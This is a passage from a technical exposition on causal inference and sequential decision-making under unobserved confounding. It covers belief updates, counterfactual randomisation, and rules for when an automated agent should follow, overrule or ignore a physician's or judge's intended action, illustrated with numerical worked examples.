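- P(x'' | s', u') is the probability that a human who sees s' and u' would intend x''.
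- α is whatever number makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

In an example with invented numbers, one patient in five has a chronic illness that never goes away. Patients tell their physician about the illness, but the hospital's system has no record of it. The physician also weighs factors that don't affect the outcome, so at any visit she intends to withhold the drug with probability 0.7 if the patient is ill and 0.3 if not. With the drug, a low corticosteroid level stays low with probability 0.5 in ill patients and 0.7 in others.

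At the first visit the level is low and the physician intends to withhold the drug, but the agent gives it. At the second visit the level is again low and she again intends to withhold the drug.

| Step | Ill | Not ill |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first visit | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Belief after the first intention | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Multiply by the probability of a low level after the drug | 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.184 | 0.63 × 0.7 = 0.442 |
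| Multiply by the probability of intending to withhold | 0.184 × 0.7 = 0.129 | 0.442 × 0.3 = 0.133 |
| Belief after the second intention | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Suppose the drug gives a healthy score with probability 0.8 in patients without the illness and 0.3 in patients with it, while withholding the drug gives 0.6 in both. If only the next score matters, the drug is better when the probability of illness is below 0.4. The agent was therefore right to override the physician at the first visit and should follow her at the second, even though the level and her intention were the same both times. If she had intended to *give* the drug at the first visit, the agent's belief at the second would be only 0.15, and it should override her again.

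If the factor were drawn anew at every visit, the belief would start again from 0.20 each time and reach 0.37 whenever she hesitated. The agent would then always override her, and her earlier opinions would be of no use to it.

A lasting factor also shortens the time the agent needs the physician. If a patient is ill, the physician's intentions over about 13 visits would typically raise the agent's belief that the patient is ill from 0.2 to 0.95, after which another opinion adds little. With a memoryless factor, the agent has to ask at every visit.

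Theorem 13 does not use rewards as evidence, because Zhang and Bareinboim's history does not include them. An agent that sees the health score can multiply each term in the sum by the probability of that score. In the example, assuming the score and the next level are otherwise unrelated, a healthy score after the first dose would lower the final belief from 0.49 to 0.27 and an unhealthy one would raise it to 0.77, so the decision at the second visit depends on the score.

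### The need for a model of the human

In an MDPUC, a designer only needs to estimate how each action turns out at each combination of state and intention, without having to say what the hidden factor is. The belief update requires a much more detailed model, which specifies the possible values of the hidden factor, how it changes, and how the human responds to each value.

The same problem arises in robotics under "shared autonomy", where a robot helps a user whose goal it has to infer from the user's commands. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the standard formulation, a POMDP in which the hidden goal stays constant and the user's policy is the observation function. This formulation assumes the robot knows the set of goals, the user's policy and the dynamics in advance. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*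 (2026) studies a construction task in which human and robot have private targets, and likewise notes that the robot needs a model of how the human behaves given each target.

Errors in this model accumulate when the factor lasts, whereas with a memoryless factor they would affect only one decision at a time. Suppose the physician intends to withhold the drug with probability 0.55 if the patient is ill and 0.45 if not, but the agent still assumes 0.7 and 0.3. After five intentions to withhold, and ignoring the levels and scores, the agent's belief in the illness is about 0.95 when it should be 0.41. Similarly, if the physician hesitates once and then repeats herself out of habit, she supplies only one piece of evidence, but the update counts it again at every visit.

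If the hidden factor is fixed for each patient, past records may help a designer build the model. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, call such a factor a "global" confounder and give an unrecorded genetic condition as an example. They sort whole patient histories into clusters with different transitions, and each cluster stands for one value of the factor. This requires long histories and noticeable differences between the clusters' transitions. The designer could then estimate the physician's decision rule within each cluster.

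### What planning costs

Planning in an ordinary MDP takes time that grows polynomially with the MDP's size. Planning in a POMDP is much harder, and Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) give two reasons in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. Planning from full histories suffers from the "curse of history", because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Planning from beliefs suffers from the "curse of dimensionality", because a fine enough grid of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of hidden states. Exact planning is PSPACE-hard, so it is thought to be harder than NP-complete problems. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) note in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that, for an infinite horizon with discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value. A designer can avoid this undecidability,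 but not the other difficulties, by ignoring rewards too distant to matter.

These are worst cases, and the chronic illness example is much easier. The agent's belief about the illness is a single number, so a grid in steps of 0.01 has 101 points for each level and intention. Three lasting yes-or-no factors have eight combinations, and a grid with the same steps has about 26 billion points. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on how many lasting factors the designer needs.

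Both papers also give conditions under which approximate planning takes quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Golowich and colleagues require that different beliefs lead to noticeably different observations, and prove that a short recent history is then almost as good as a complete one. Their condition needs at least as many possible observations as states. If the agent sees only the level and the intention of a physician with two options, the condition can hold when the hidden factor has two values but not when it has three.

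Dobson and colleagues use a weaker condition. It requires a rule that guesses the hidden state from the current observation and is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. In the illness example, guessing "ill" whenever the physician would withhold the drug gives ρ = 0.7, whereas a coin toss gives 0.5. A random guess among m hidden values is right with probability 1/m, so the condition holds for any hidden factor with few values, even if the human's intention is uninformative. The exponent in the running time is proportional to 1/ρ, so a more informative human makes planning faster. The guarantee applies when the number of steps is finite and the agent observes the rewards.

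### Short histories and approximate beliefs

The simplest substitute for a belief is to add the last few states, intentions and actions to the current state and plan as in an MDP. With two levels and two treatments, each added step multiplies the number of enlarged states by 8, so three steps turn 4 states into 2,048. This method works well when the hidden factor drifts, because old evidence about it becomes less useful, but poorly for a fixed illness, where a hesitation two years ago is as informative as one last month. For a fixed illness, a running count of the physician's hesitations would preserve more information in less space.

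Golowich and colleagues note that even finding the best memoryless policy, which uses only the latest observation, is NP-hard in general.

Another shortcut keeps the belief but simplifies the planning. The agent computes Q_u(s, x) for each hidden value u as if it could see u, then chooses the action with the highest average, Σ_u b(u) Q_u(s, x). *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) uses this method, known as QMDP or hindsight optimisation. The method assumes the agent is about to learn the hidden value, so it assigns no value to gathering information. This does little harm when the user gives commands continuously or the physician states an intention at every visit, but it makes the method a poor choice for an agent that has to decide whether to ask.

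Better measurement can make all of this unnecessary. Bruns-Smith and Zhou discuss a published diabetes model whose state is HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. Kidney function affects both the course of the disease and the recommended treatment, so leaving it out creates a confounder, and recording it would remove the problem. Good proxies can also help. They think frailty can count as memoryless if the state includes up-to-date assessments of how well the patient functions, but that medical records are unlikely to contain such good proxies for socioeconomic status.

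### How a lasting confounder shows in the data

A designer who wrongly assumes a memoryless confounder can often discover the mistake from ordinary records. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under conditions that rule out two dependences cancelling by coincidence, the confounders are memoryless exactly when the recorded process is Markov. This means that older entries don't help predict the human's next action once the current state is known, or the next state once both the current state and that action are known.

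The chronic illness would fail this test. Ignoring the information in the levels, the physician withholds the drug at 38 per cent of visits overall, but at 45 per cent of visits after she withheld a dose and 34 per cent after she gave one. With a memoryless confounder, both figures would be 38. A physician who merely tends to repeat her last decision would produce a similar pattern, so a randomised trial is a useful check. The XOR model also fails, because when the human is in charge, the second choice equals the first state 60 per cent of the time, whatever the second state is.

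To run the test, Bruns-Smith and Zhou predict the next state with and without one more step of history and check whether the extra step reduces the error. Shi, Wan and colleagues developed a more general test in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020). They add steps of history until the test no longer rejects the Markov property, and if it still rejects after many steps, they suspect a POMDP. In a POMDP the hidden state links the distant past directly to the future, so in general no fixed number of steps is enough to make the process Markov.

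Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a small data set may not reveal the dependence. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024) adds that testing one history length after another does not reliably converge on the right one, because each test can raise a false alarm. Longer histories also reduce the effective sample size, in the worst case exponentially with the number of added steps. The designer then removes a bias but gets estimates too noisy to use. If the data keep failing the test, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against their own method and recommend richer measurement or a POMDP.

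## Learning the missing quantities by experiment

If the hidden factors are memoryless, a designer can plan using the state and the human's intention, but still needs to estimate what happens when the agent overrides the human. Records from when the human was in control contain no such cases. An ordinary randomised trial contains many, but mixes them with cases in which the randomly assigned action matched the human's intention. The designer can separate the two by recording the intention before each random assignment.

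### The Greedy Casino

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented casino. Its researchers have found that sober gamblers avoid slot machines that blink and make noise, while drunk gamblers seek them out. A gambler arrives at one of a pair of machines, one blinking and one not, and either stays or switches to its neighbour. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and half of them arrive at a blinking machine, independently of each other. The machines have cameras that detect drunkenness, and the casino sets the odds accordingly:

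| Gambler | Machine on arrival | Natural choice | Chance of winning, natural choice | Chance of winning, opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | Stay | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | Switch | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk | Not blinking | Switch | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drunk | Blinking | Stay | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15 per cent of the time, whether they stay or switch. The law requires a payout of at least 30 per cent, so inspectors investigate. They recruit players at random, toss a coin to decide whether each one stays or switches, and find that both options pay exactly 30 per cent. The casino passes the inspection. Standard learning algorithms do no better than the coin, because the two options really do have the same average. But a gambler who notices which way they are leaning and does the opposite wins 45 per cent of the time. Even someone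 who knew about the drink and the blinking could not beat that, since the opposite choice is better in every row of the table. (One passage of the 2026 text prints 0.15 as the average for the randomised options, but its own payout table implies 0.30.)

The inspectors' coin cut the link between hidden factors and the action. Half the players they told to stay would have stayed anyway, and these players won 15 per cent of the time. The other half would have switched if left to choose, but won 45 per cent of the time when told to stay. The inspectors' data show only the average of 30 per cent, because nothing in them separates the two groups. Zhang and Bareinboim wrote in 2016 that standard randomisation "washes out" the information in the natural decision. Nobody can recover it afterwards, because a player whom the coin sends to a machine may never have decided which one to play.

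### Randomising after the human has decided

Counterfactual randomisation keeps the coin but moves it to a later point in the decision:

1. Observe the state s.
2. Let the human deliberate until they settle on an action x', and stop them just before they carry it out.
3. Record x'.
4. Choose the action x at random, with a device that has no connection to the case.
5. Carry out x, then record the reward and the next state.
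6. Average the results separately for every combination of s, x' and x.

In the second step, only the final choice counts as the intention. If a physician first leans towards the drug but then decides against it, her intention is to withhold it, and a researcher who interrupts her too early will record the wrong one.

The averages in the last step are the "imagining" quantities that the planner needs:

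E[Y | s, x', x] = E[Y_x | s, x']

The left side is an ordinary average from the experiment's data. It equals the counterfactual on the right because the coin makes the action independent of the hidden factors among cases with the same state and intention. An ordinary trial also achieves this independence, but only for all intentions together.

Suppose the hospital assigns treatment by coin flip at 400 of the simulated physician's visits, all with a low corticosteroid level. She intends to give the drug at about 200 of them, so each combination of intention and treatment has about 100 visits. The hospital should see about 85 healthy scores in each of the two groups where the treatment differs from her intention, and about 25 in each of the two where it matches. A difference that large could hardly be chance. Someone who analysed the same visits but ignored her intentions would find about 110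 healthy scores out of 200 with either treatment, and conclude that the choice did not matter.

The designer does not need to know what the hidden factors are, and the physician does not need to be able to explain her decision or even put it into words. In *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, Raghavan and Bareinboim mention that an intention can also be read from physical gestures before the decision.

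An agent can also learn while it works. In the simplest version that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, it chooses actions at random for a fixed number of rounds, then chooses the action with the best average for the intention it has just heard. A more efficient version is based on the standard upper confidence bound (UCB) method. The agent adds a bonus of √(log(1/δ) / 2n) to each average, where n is the number of times it has tried that action after that intention and δ is a small error probability, and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus favours rarely tried actions until the agent has tried them often enough. The agent's regret, which is its total shortfall compared with the best consulting policy, then grows no faster than a constant times K√(T log T) for K actions and T rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

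If an agent ignores intentions, its shortfall per round may never shrink. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that in some MDPUC the shortfall is at least 0.08 per step, which matches the gap between 90 and 82 per cent in their stockroom example. For bandits they give 0.5 per round and refer to the casino, but the gap there is only 0.15. A gap of 0.5 is still possible, for example in a game where a fair coin determines the player's inclination and the opposite choice always wins.

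### What existing data already contain

Some of the averages need no experiment. If the hidden inputs u would have led the human to choose x anyway, then replacing the human's equation with the constant x changes nothing:

if X(u) = x, then Y_x(u) = Y(u)

This is the composition axiom, which Raghavan and Bareinboim call the consistency property. It is why the physician's records can supply the entries where the agent takes the action the physician intended. With K actions, the records cover K of the K² combinations of intention and action in each state, which is half of them for two actions and a tenth for ten.

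With two actions, an ordinary trial supplies the rest, by the subtraction that gave 0.85 for the physician's patients with a low level. The general formula, for x other than x', is

E[Y_x | s, x'] = ( E[Y_x | s] − E[Y | s, x] P(x | s) ) / P(x' | s)

For the casino this is (0.30 − 0.075) / 0.5 = 0.45, so after the trial the inspectors had enough data to expose it. Suspicious patrons had already collected data on how gamblers fared when they played freely, but the state dismissed those data as invalid because they were observational, and its trial then cleared the casino. Bareinboim and colleagues say that no combination of passive observation and ordinary trials determines these quantities in general, with a footnote excepting the two-action case. Their casino and stockroom examples both fall under that exception, so they are good reasons to care about intentions but don't require a new kind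 of experiment.

The same subtraction works for transitions, with "the next state is s'" as the outcome. At the job-training centre, the trial's 0.525 and the records' 0.3 give (0.525 − 0.5 × 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.75 for the applicants whom the attendant would have treated differently. In an MDPUC, the records also show how often the human intends each action in each state. A hospital with two treatments, good records and trial data that include the patients' levels could therefore fill in the whole planning table, and would not need to ask a physician anything until the agent was in service.

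The subtraction has two practical weaknesses. It divides by P(x' | s), so it magnifies errors when the intention is rare. If the physician intended to withhold the drug at only 5 per cent of visits, an error of 0.02 in the trial's average would become an error of 0.4 in the answer. It also assumes that the trial and the records describe the same kind of patient, the same treatment and the same physician. Sometimes an impossible result shows that they do not. If the physician gave the drug at 90 per cent of visits with a success rate of 0.25, and a trial found 0.55, the formula would give a probability of 3.25.

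### Three or more actions

With three actions, the formula gives one equation with two unknowns. In the earlier example of three drugs, each drug worked half of the time in both the records and the trial. When the physician intended drug A, drug C worked with probability 0.9 and drug B with probability 0.1. When she intended B, the probabilities were 0.9 for A and 0.1 for C, and when she intended C, they were 0.9 for B and 0.1 for A. A second physician with every 0.9 and 0.1 swapped would produce exactly the same records and trial results. The trial's average for drug C shows only that its success rates among patients intended for A and patients intended for B add up to 1. An agent that mistook one physician for the other would cure one patient in ten instead of nine in ten.

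Counterfactual randomisation resolves this, and the older data reduce the amount of it that the designer needs. Once an experiment has shown that C works with probability 0.9 when the physician intends A, subtraction gives 0.1 for the patients intended for B. Each action's trial average saves one combination in this way:

| Actions | Combinations of intention and action | From records | From an ordinary trial, by subtraction | Left for counterfactual randomisation |
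|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

These counts are for a single state. If the experiment measures all the combinations anyway, subtraction provides a second estimate of each one, and the designer can average the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. Combining sources like this is called data fusion, which Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim applied to online learners in 2017. The table also shows that old data help a lot with three treatments but hardly at all with ten, so a designer with many actions might do better to group them first, for example into "increase the dose", "keep it" and "reduce it".

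### How much of a head start the records give

In an online experiment in their 2022 paper, Zhang and Bareinboim let agents learn the physician example from scratch. The agent that used counterfactual randomisation converged after 25 episodes and averaged about 79.3 per episode, against 50.2 for an agent that ignored the physician's intentions, 49.2 for random treatment and 19.2 for the physician herself. Another agent, which started with 5,000 samples from the physician's records in the entries where intention and action agree, converged after 2 episodes and reached nearly the same average.

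The records therefore save time but do not lead to a better policy. In the 2016 version of the experiment, the total reward over 250 episodes was 20,574 with the records and 20,335 without them. The difference of 239 is worth about three episodes of good treatment. That gain is small in a simulation, but in a real hospital it would mean fewer patients treated badly while the agent learned.

Raghavan and Bareinboim warn that the common practice of starting a learning algorithm with past data can slow it down if the human's choices were confounded. An agent that ignores intentions has a single entry for each action, so the past data go into that entry and may make the wrong action look better. The agent then needs many trials to correct this. An agent with separate entries for each intention avoids the problem because the past data are correct for those entries.

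The paper's algorithm relies rather heavily on the records. It treats the recorded averages as known and updates its estimates only after overriding the human. If the physician or her patients have changed since the records were made, the agent will keep using the old averages to estimate the results of following her, however many times it follows her. A more cautious design would give the records the weight of a limited number of cases, so that new results could outweigh them.

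### What no experiment can sample

Raghavan and Bareinboim ask which counterfactual quantities an experimenter can observe directly. They call a distribution "realisable" if some sequence of physical actions on a single case yields a sample from it, whatever the unknown equations behind the causal diagram are. The permitted actions are selecting a case, reading a variable, randomising a variable in the ordinary way (which erases its natural value), and randomising it while keeping that value.

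Being realisable differs from being identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if an analyst can compute it from existing data and the assumptions in the diagram. With three drugs, the average outcome of drug C among patients intended for drug A is not identifiable from the records and an ordinary trial, but it is realisable because the hospital can collect the data needed to estimate it.

Their only basic restriction is that a case can go through each causal mechanism at most once. A patient who has taken the drug cannot go back and not take it. Even if an antidote reversed the effect, she might have developed a tolerance, so she would count as a new case. From this they derive a simple test, which starts with a list of everything that must happen for the quantities of interest to occur and the action under which each part must happen. If the experimenter has the finest possible control over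 who or what receives the randomised value, a distribution is realisable exactly when no variable appears in the list under two different conditions.

For the physician's patients, the test gives these answers:

| What the hospital wants to know about the same visit | Realisable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The physician's intention, and the score under the treatment that the coin chose | Yes | The intention and the score each occur once |
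| The score with the drug, and the score without it | No | The score would have to occur twice |
| Her intention, the score under her own decision, and the score under the opposite one | No | The score would have to occur twice |

The second row is what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. They usually assume it, whereas Raghavan and Bareinboim derive it from the restriction on mechanisms. A planner needs only the first row, since the best consulting policy depends only on averages for each state, intention and action.

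Some of the test's results are less obvious. If a drug affects both the health score and a side effect, but only through its concentration in the blood, no experiment can sample the score with the drug and the side effect without it for the same visit, because the concentration can take only one value per visit. By contrast, if one college office decides on admission and another on financial aid, each from its own copy of an application, an experimenter can send them copies with names that suggest different racial groups and observe both decisions about one invented applicant. This works only if each office sees only its own copy and responds to the name solely as a sign of race, which Raghavan and Bareinboim acknowledge are strong assumptions.

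Finer control of this kind can beat consulting. In another of their simulations, Alice wants to limit her time on a social network that exploits her habits. She keeps to her limit on 65 per cent of evenings if she follows her inclination to use her phone or her desktop, on 70 per cent if she picks a device at random and on 75 per cent if she always does the opposite of her inclination. She can also log in on a fixed device first to see which advertisements she gets, and then choose her device for the evening. The advertisements depend on whether she is hungry, a hidden factor that her inclination does not reveal. If she uses them to decide whether to follow or reverse her inclination, she keeps to her limit on 80 per cent of evenings. The design assumes that the first login does not affect how the evening goes.

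### The drug court

Raghavan and Bareinboim's other simulation is closer to the problem of taking over an expert's job. A judge in an invented drug court assigns each offender to counselling or to a peer-support group, and the outcome is good if the offender does not re-offend within three months. A standard score classifies 80 per cent of the offenders as low-risk and the rest as high-risk. The judge also notices things the score leaves out, such as how an offender speaks and behaves.

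Her records show good outcomes for 75 per cent of high-risk offenders but only 25 per cent of low-risk ones. In a randomised trial, counselling works for 60 per cent of both groups and peer support for 40 per cent. The overall success rates of four policies are:

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The judge decides every case | 0.35 |
| Counselling for everyone | 0.60 |
| The judge decides high-risk cases, counselling for everyone else | 0.63 |
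| Follow the judge in high-risk cases, do the opposite in low-risk ones | 0.75 |

The third policy, which many sensible administrators would choose, uses the judge only where she does better than the trial's best treatment. It therefore ignores her opinion on low-risk offenders, which is as informative as her opinion on the others, but in the wrong direction. Using that opinion raises the success rate for 80 per cent of the cases from 0.60 to 0.75.

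Because there are only two programmes, the court could again have found the best policy without a new experiment. The judge sends 30 per cent of low-risk offenders to counselling. Among the 70 per cent she sends to peer support, counselling would work for (0.60 − 0.3 × 0.25) / 0.7, or 75 per cent. Among those she sends to counselling, peer support would work for (0.40 − 0.7 × 0.25) / 0.3, also 75 per cent.

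The simulation also compares two ways of learning the policy, over 1,000 cases and 200 repetitions. One agent treats the judge's intention as context, like the risk score, and learns every entry from its own experience. The other uses the records to fill in the entries for following her. The first agent needed about 200 more cases to settle on the best choices, which could be several years' work for a small court. Raghavan and Bareinboim class the slower agent as merely interventional and the faster one as counterfactual, but these labels exaggerate the difference. Both agents observe the judge's intention before they decide, and both override her if that seems better. They differ only in the second agent's head start from the records, which the causal model shows are valid for exactly those entries.

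### Experiments with real people

In all of these simulations, an equation produces the intention and the agent reads it without error. Raghavan and Bareinboim explicitly assume that reading or randomising a variable does not disturb any other mechanism. This is easy to accept for a slot machine, but asking a physician or a judge what they intend to do may change the answer.

The simplest failure is that people misstate what they would have done. Suppose that at one visit in five, at random, the physician states the opposite of her true intention. At a low level, reversing her statement then gives a healthy score with probability 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.73, and following it gives 0.37. An experiment that records her statements measures both figures correctly. The agent learns the value of what she says, which is also what it will hear once deployed, so her errors make her statements less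 informative but do not mislead it.

Data fusion is more fragile, because the records contain her actions and the experiment contains her statements. A designer who started from the records would enter 0.25 for following her and, by subtraction, 0.85 for reversing her. The policy would still be right, but the estimated gain over acting alone would be 0.30 per visit instead of the true 0.18. A hospital that had to pay for her time might make the wrong decision because of that overestimate.

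The hospital can use the experiment to check whether her stated intentions are honest. At about half of the visits, the coin selects the action she said she intended. If her statements are honest, the results of those visits should match the records. In 200 such visits at a low level, the hospital would expect about 50 healthy scores if her statements were honest and about 74 if one in five was false. It can also compare how often she states each intention with how often she used to choose each action. Neither comparison requires extra data.

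Some false statements are systematic. A physician who knows her answers are being written down may name whatever the guideline recommends. Her answer then depends only on the recorded state and gives no information about mood or wealth, however much her real decisions used to depend on them. The experiment would correctly show that consulting her under these conditions is useless, but not that she knows nothing. Letting her enter the order as usual and intercepting it would probably bring the answers closer to her actual decisions than asking for her opinion, but it would be more intrusive.

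People may also behave differently once they expect the coin to overrule them. If the physician's decision has no effect on the treatment, she has little reason to ask how the patient is feeling, and her intention becomes a guess. The designer can reduce this problem by using a biased coin. For example, the agent could carry out her intention at a randomly chosen 80 per cent of visits and override it at the rest. Among visits with the same state and intention, the action is still independent of the hidden factors, so the averages remain valid. However, the averages for overridden visits would be less precise. Of 400 visits at a low level, only about 80 would show what happens when the agent overrides her, instead of about 200 with a fair coin.

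The hospital should also ask for the physician's intention before showing her the agent's recommendation, because it needs the decision she would have made unaided. It should keep some randomness after the experiment ends. If she started to reverse her own statements, an agent that always reverses her would notice if its results collapsed, but it would have no recent data on whether following her had become the better choice.

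Even when people report their intentions honestly and attentively, collecting enough data takes time. A conventional calculation requires about 400 cases per treatment to detect a difference of 0.10 between two success rates near one half. If the difference applies only when the physician has a particular intention, and she has it at 5 per cent of visits in a given state, the hospital needs about 16,000 visits in that state to obtain the 800 cases. At each visit she has to examine the patient and reach a decision that the agent may discard. In other jobs there may be no opportunity to ask people what they intend. A driver who brakes in an emergency forms the intention and acts on it almost at once, and intercepting the pedal for an experiment would be dangerous.

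Finally, randomising can itself help or harm the people in the experiment, depending on how good the human's choices are. If a fair coin chose the programme, the success rate during the experiment would rise from 0.25 to 0.50 for the drug court's low-risk offenders, because the judge chooses so poorly for them, but fall from 0.75 to 0.50 for high-risk offenders. The court could not justify the experiment on high-risk offenders to an ethics committee when records and an existing trial already give the answer. With more than two programmes, those sources would not give the answer, and the court would have to limit the harm from experimenting, for instance by overriding the judge in only a small share of high-risk cases and stopping as soon as the results for an alternative were clearly worse.

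## Deciding when to consult, when to defer and when to act alone

A designer with estimates for every combination of state, intention and action can reduce the best consulting policy to a simple instruction for each state about what to do with the human's intention. In some states the instruction is to disregard the intention, so the agent has no reason to ask about it.

### Follow, overrule or ignore

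With two actions, a policy can respond to the human's intention in only four ways. It can copy the intention, do the opposite, always take the first action or always take the second. The last two both ignore the intention, which leaves three kinds of instruction: follow, overrule and ignore. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, derive them for a clinician who makes one treatment decision. Let

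τ(s, x') = E[Y_1 | s, x'] − E[Y_0 | s, x']

be the average benefit of treatment in state s among patients for whom the clinician intends x', where 1 means treating and 0 means not treating. The instruction is then:

- Follow if treatment helps the patients she would treat and harms the others: τ(s, 1) ≥ 0 and τ(s, 0) < 0.
- Overrule, by doing the opposite, if τ(s, 1) < 0 and τ(s, 0) ≥ 0.
- Ignore her intention and take the action with the better average if τ has the same sign for both groups.

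A corollary in the same paper gives a test that doesn't need separate figures for the two groups. The agent should carry out the intended action x' if usual care in that state does at least as well as giving everyone the other action. Patients for whom the clinician would have chosen the other action fare the same in both cases, so any difference comes from those for whom she intends x'. If usual care does better than both treating everyone and treating no one, the agent should follow the clinician's intention. If it does worse than both, the agent should overrule her intention, and if it falls between them, the agent should ignore it.

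| Case | Usual care | Drug for everyone | Drug for no one | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North hospital | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Follow |
| South hospital | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Ignore, and give the drug |
| Simulated physician, low level | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Overrule |
| Simulated physician, high level | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Overrule |

A hospital could get all three averages from a single trial that randomly assigns each patient to the drug, to no drug or to the physician's choice. Stensrud and colleagues suggest this design for decisions about admission to intensive care. Nobody has to record what the physician intended in the first two arms. But this shortcut fails when there are three or more actions. In the earlier three-drug example, usual care and every trial arm had a success rate of 0.5, yet an agent that knew which drug the physician intended could reach 0.9.

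For repeated decisions, the outcome Y has to include the future, so the designer adds γW(next state) to the immediate reward. Deferring is right in state s after intention x' exactly when

Q(s, x', x') = max_x Q(s, x', x)

The agent should defer only if the human's intended action is the best one in the cases where the human intends it. The benefit of deferring can come entirely from its effect on the future, as in the modified job-training centre, where following the attendant helps only by leading to a better salary status next time.

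This condition applies to each intention separately. With three actions, the agent may have to defer when the physician intends drug A but give drug C when she intends drug B. Three intentions and three actions allow 27 possible rules, so a rule for overruling the physician must specify which intended actions to replace and what to replace them with.

An instruction to overrule should prompt an investigation, because it means an expert systematically does the wrong thing with useful information. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who noticed that women sent to elite teaching wards because of expected complications were dying more often of puerperal fever. An overrule instruction would have sent them elsewhere. Semmelweis traced the deaths to physicians who came to operate on these women straight from autopsies, with unwashed hands.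 Handwashing was a better remedy than permanently reversing the admissions.

Overruling is also the least stable of the three instructions. Physicians who learn from a study that the opposite of what they intend would be better may well change how they decide, while those who learn that their intentions are right have no reason to. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking clinicians what they would have intended had they not seen the study, though few people could answer that reliably. They also describe a system that shows the physician the recommendation for each possible intention, so that she can use it without disclosing her own. But she can still disregard the recommendation, and the policy's guarantees don't cover what she does then.

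### Full handover

In many semi-autonomous systems, either the human or the machine is in control at any moment and decides alone. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives a rule for switching control in such systems based on expected future costs. Control should pass to the human when the expected cost of continuing under the machine is sufficiently higher than under the human, given the cost of switching and how readily the human takes over. The human can seize control, but the machine regains it only if both agree.

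Giving control to the human means deferring, and giving it to the machine means acting alone. With two actions, handover can carry out the instructions to follow and to ignore, but not to overrule. This limit loses nothing in the capable variant from Zhang and Bareinboim's 2016 paper, because deferring is already the best policy there. In the physician example, the best handover policy never gives the physician control, so it is worth no more than acting alone. The administrator's policy in the drug court is also a handover. It lets the judge decide only the high-risk cases, and it misses the gain from overruling her in the others.

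Handover has a practical advantage, however, because a physician in control knows that her decision will take effect. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) start from this advantage in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*. They doubt that clinicians would keep reporting thoughtful intentions to an algorithm that repeatedly overrides them. Under their policies, the clinician decides until a time that depends on the patient's history, and the algorithm decides from then on. At the switch, the algorithm uses the clinician's intention for that visit and her earlier actions, but afterwards it needs no further input from her.

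The best policy of this kind does at least as well as either leaving the clinician in charge throughout or using the best algorithm that ignores intentions. A policy given the clinician's intention at every step can do better still. The early handover suits diseases in which clinicians at first rely on unrecorded impressions, such as frailty, but test results and responses to treatment later provide the missing information. Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 1998 trial of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, in which physicians chose the doses for 79 per cent of the patients in the computer's arm during the first three weeks. Clotting stayed closer to its target in that arm than under usual care. The trial shows that such a policy is workable, but it does not show that three weeks is the right delay, because it did not compare handover times.

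With a memoryless confounder, a single handover captures almost none of the benefit of consulting. In the physician example, the best such policy reverses the physician's choice at the first visit and acts alone afterwards. By hand calculation, its value is 54.2, which is 0.3 more than acting alone at every visit, whereas consulting at every visit gains 28.5.

The policies also need unusual data. In an MDPUC with two treatments, the physician's records and an ordinary trial are enough to fill in the planning table. Laurendeau and colleagues do not assume that hidden factors are memoryless, and they prove that without this assumption the two sources are not enough for several successive decisions. Neither source shows how randomised treatment works in patients whom a clinician has already been treating as she sees fit. They propose a trial in which each patient still with the clinician is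 randomised at every visit, either to stay with her or to move permanently to randomised treatment. With two treatments, K visits and no other patient data, this trial has 2^(K+1) − 1 arms, or 15 for three visits, whereas a conventional sequential trial has 8. Even this design does not identify the best policy that uses the clinician's intention at every visit, because nobody records what she would have done after a patient leaves her care.

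### Whether to intervene at all

An agent that always follows the human makes no difference to the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues treat this case as part of a wider problem, mixed policy learning, in which an agent decides whether to intervene in a system and, if so, on which variables. Lee and Bareinboim had studied the question for bandits in *Structural Causal Bandits: Where to Intervene?* (2018) and showed how to use a causal diagram to rule out some choices before collecting any data.

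For a single decision without hidden confounders, letting the human decide never does better than the best fixed action, because the human's results are an average of those of the fixed actions. This argument fails when there is a hidden confounder. At the North hospital, for example, a learning agent that considers only giving the drug to everyone or to no one can do worse than the physician it replaced, no matter how long it learns.

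The hospital may also be able to influence the physician without deciding for her. Suppose her computer can display a reminder about the drug, and the reminder affects the patient's health only through her decision. The hospital could set the reminder, the drug, both or neither. Setting both is no better than setting the drug alone, because the reminder has no effect once the drug is set. If nothing hidden affects both the reminder and the patient's health, setting neither is no better than the better reminder setting, because current practice mixes the two settings. The hospital then needs numbers to choose between setting the drug alone and setting the reminder alone. The patient's mood and wealth can still influence the treatment if the hospital sets the reminder, but not if it sets the drug. At North, usual care does better than every fixed drug policy, so the better reminder setting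 must too.

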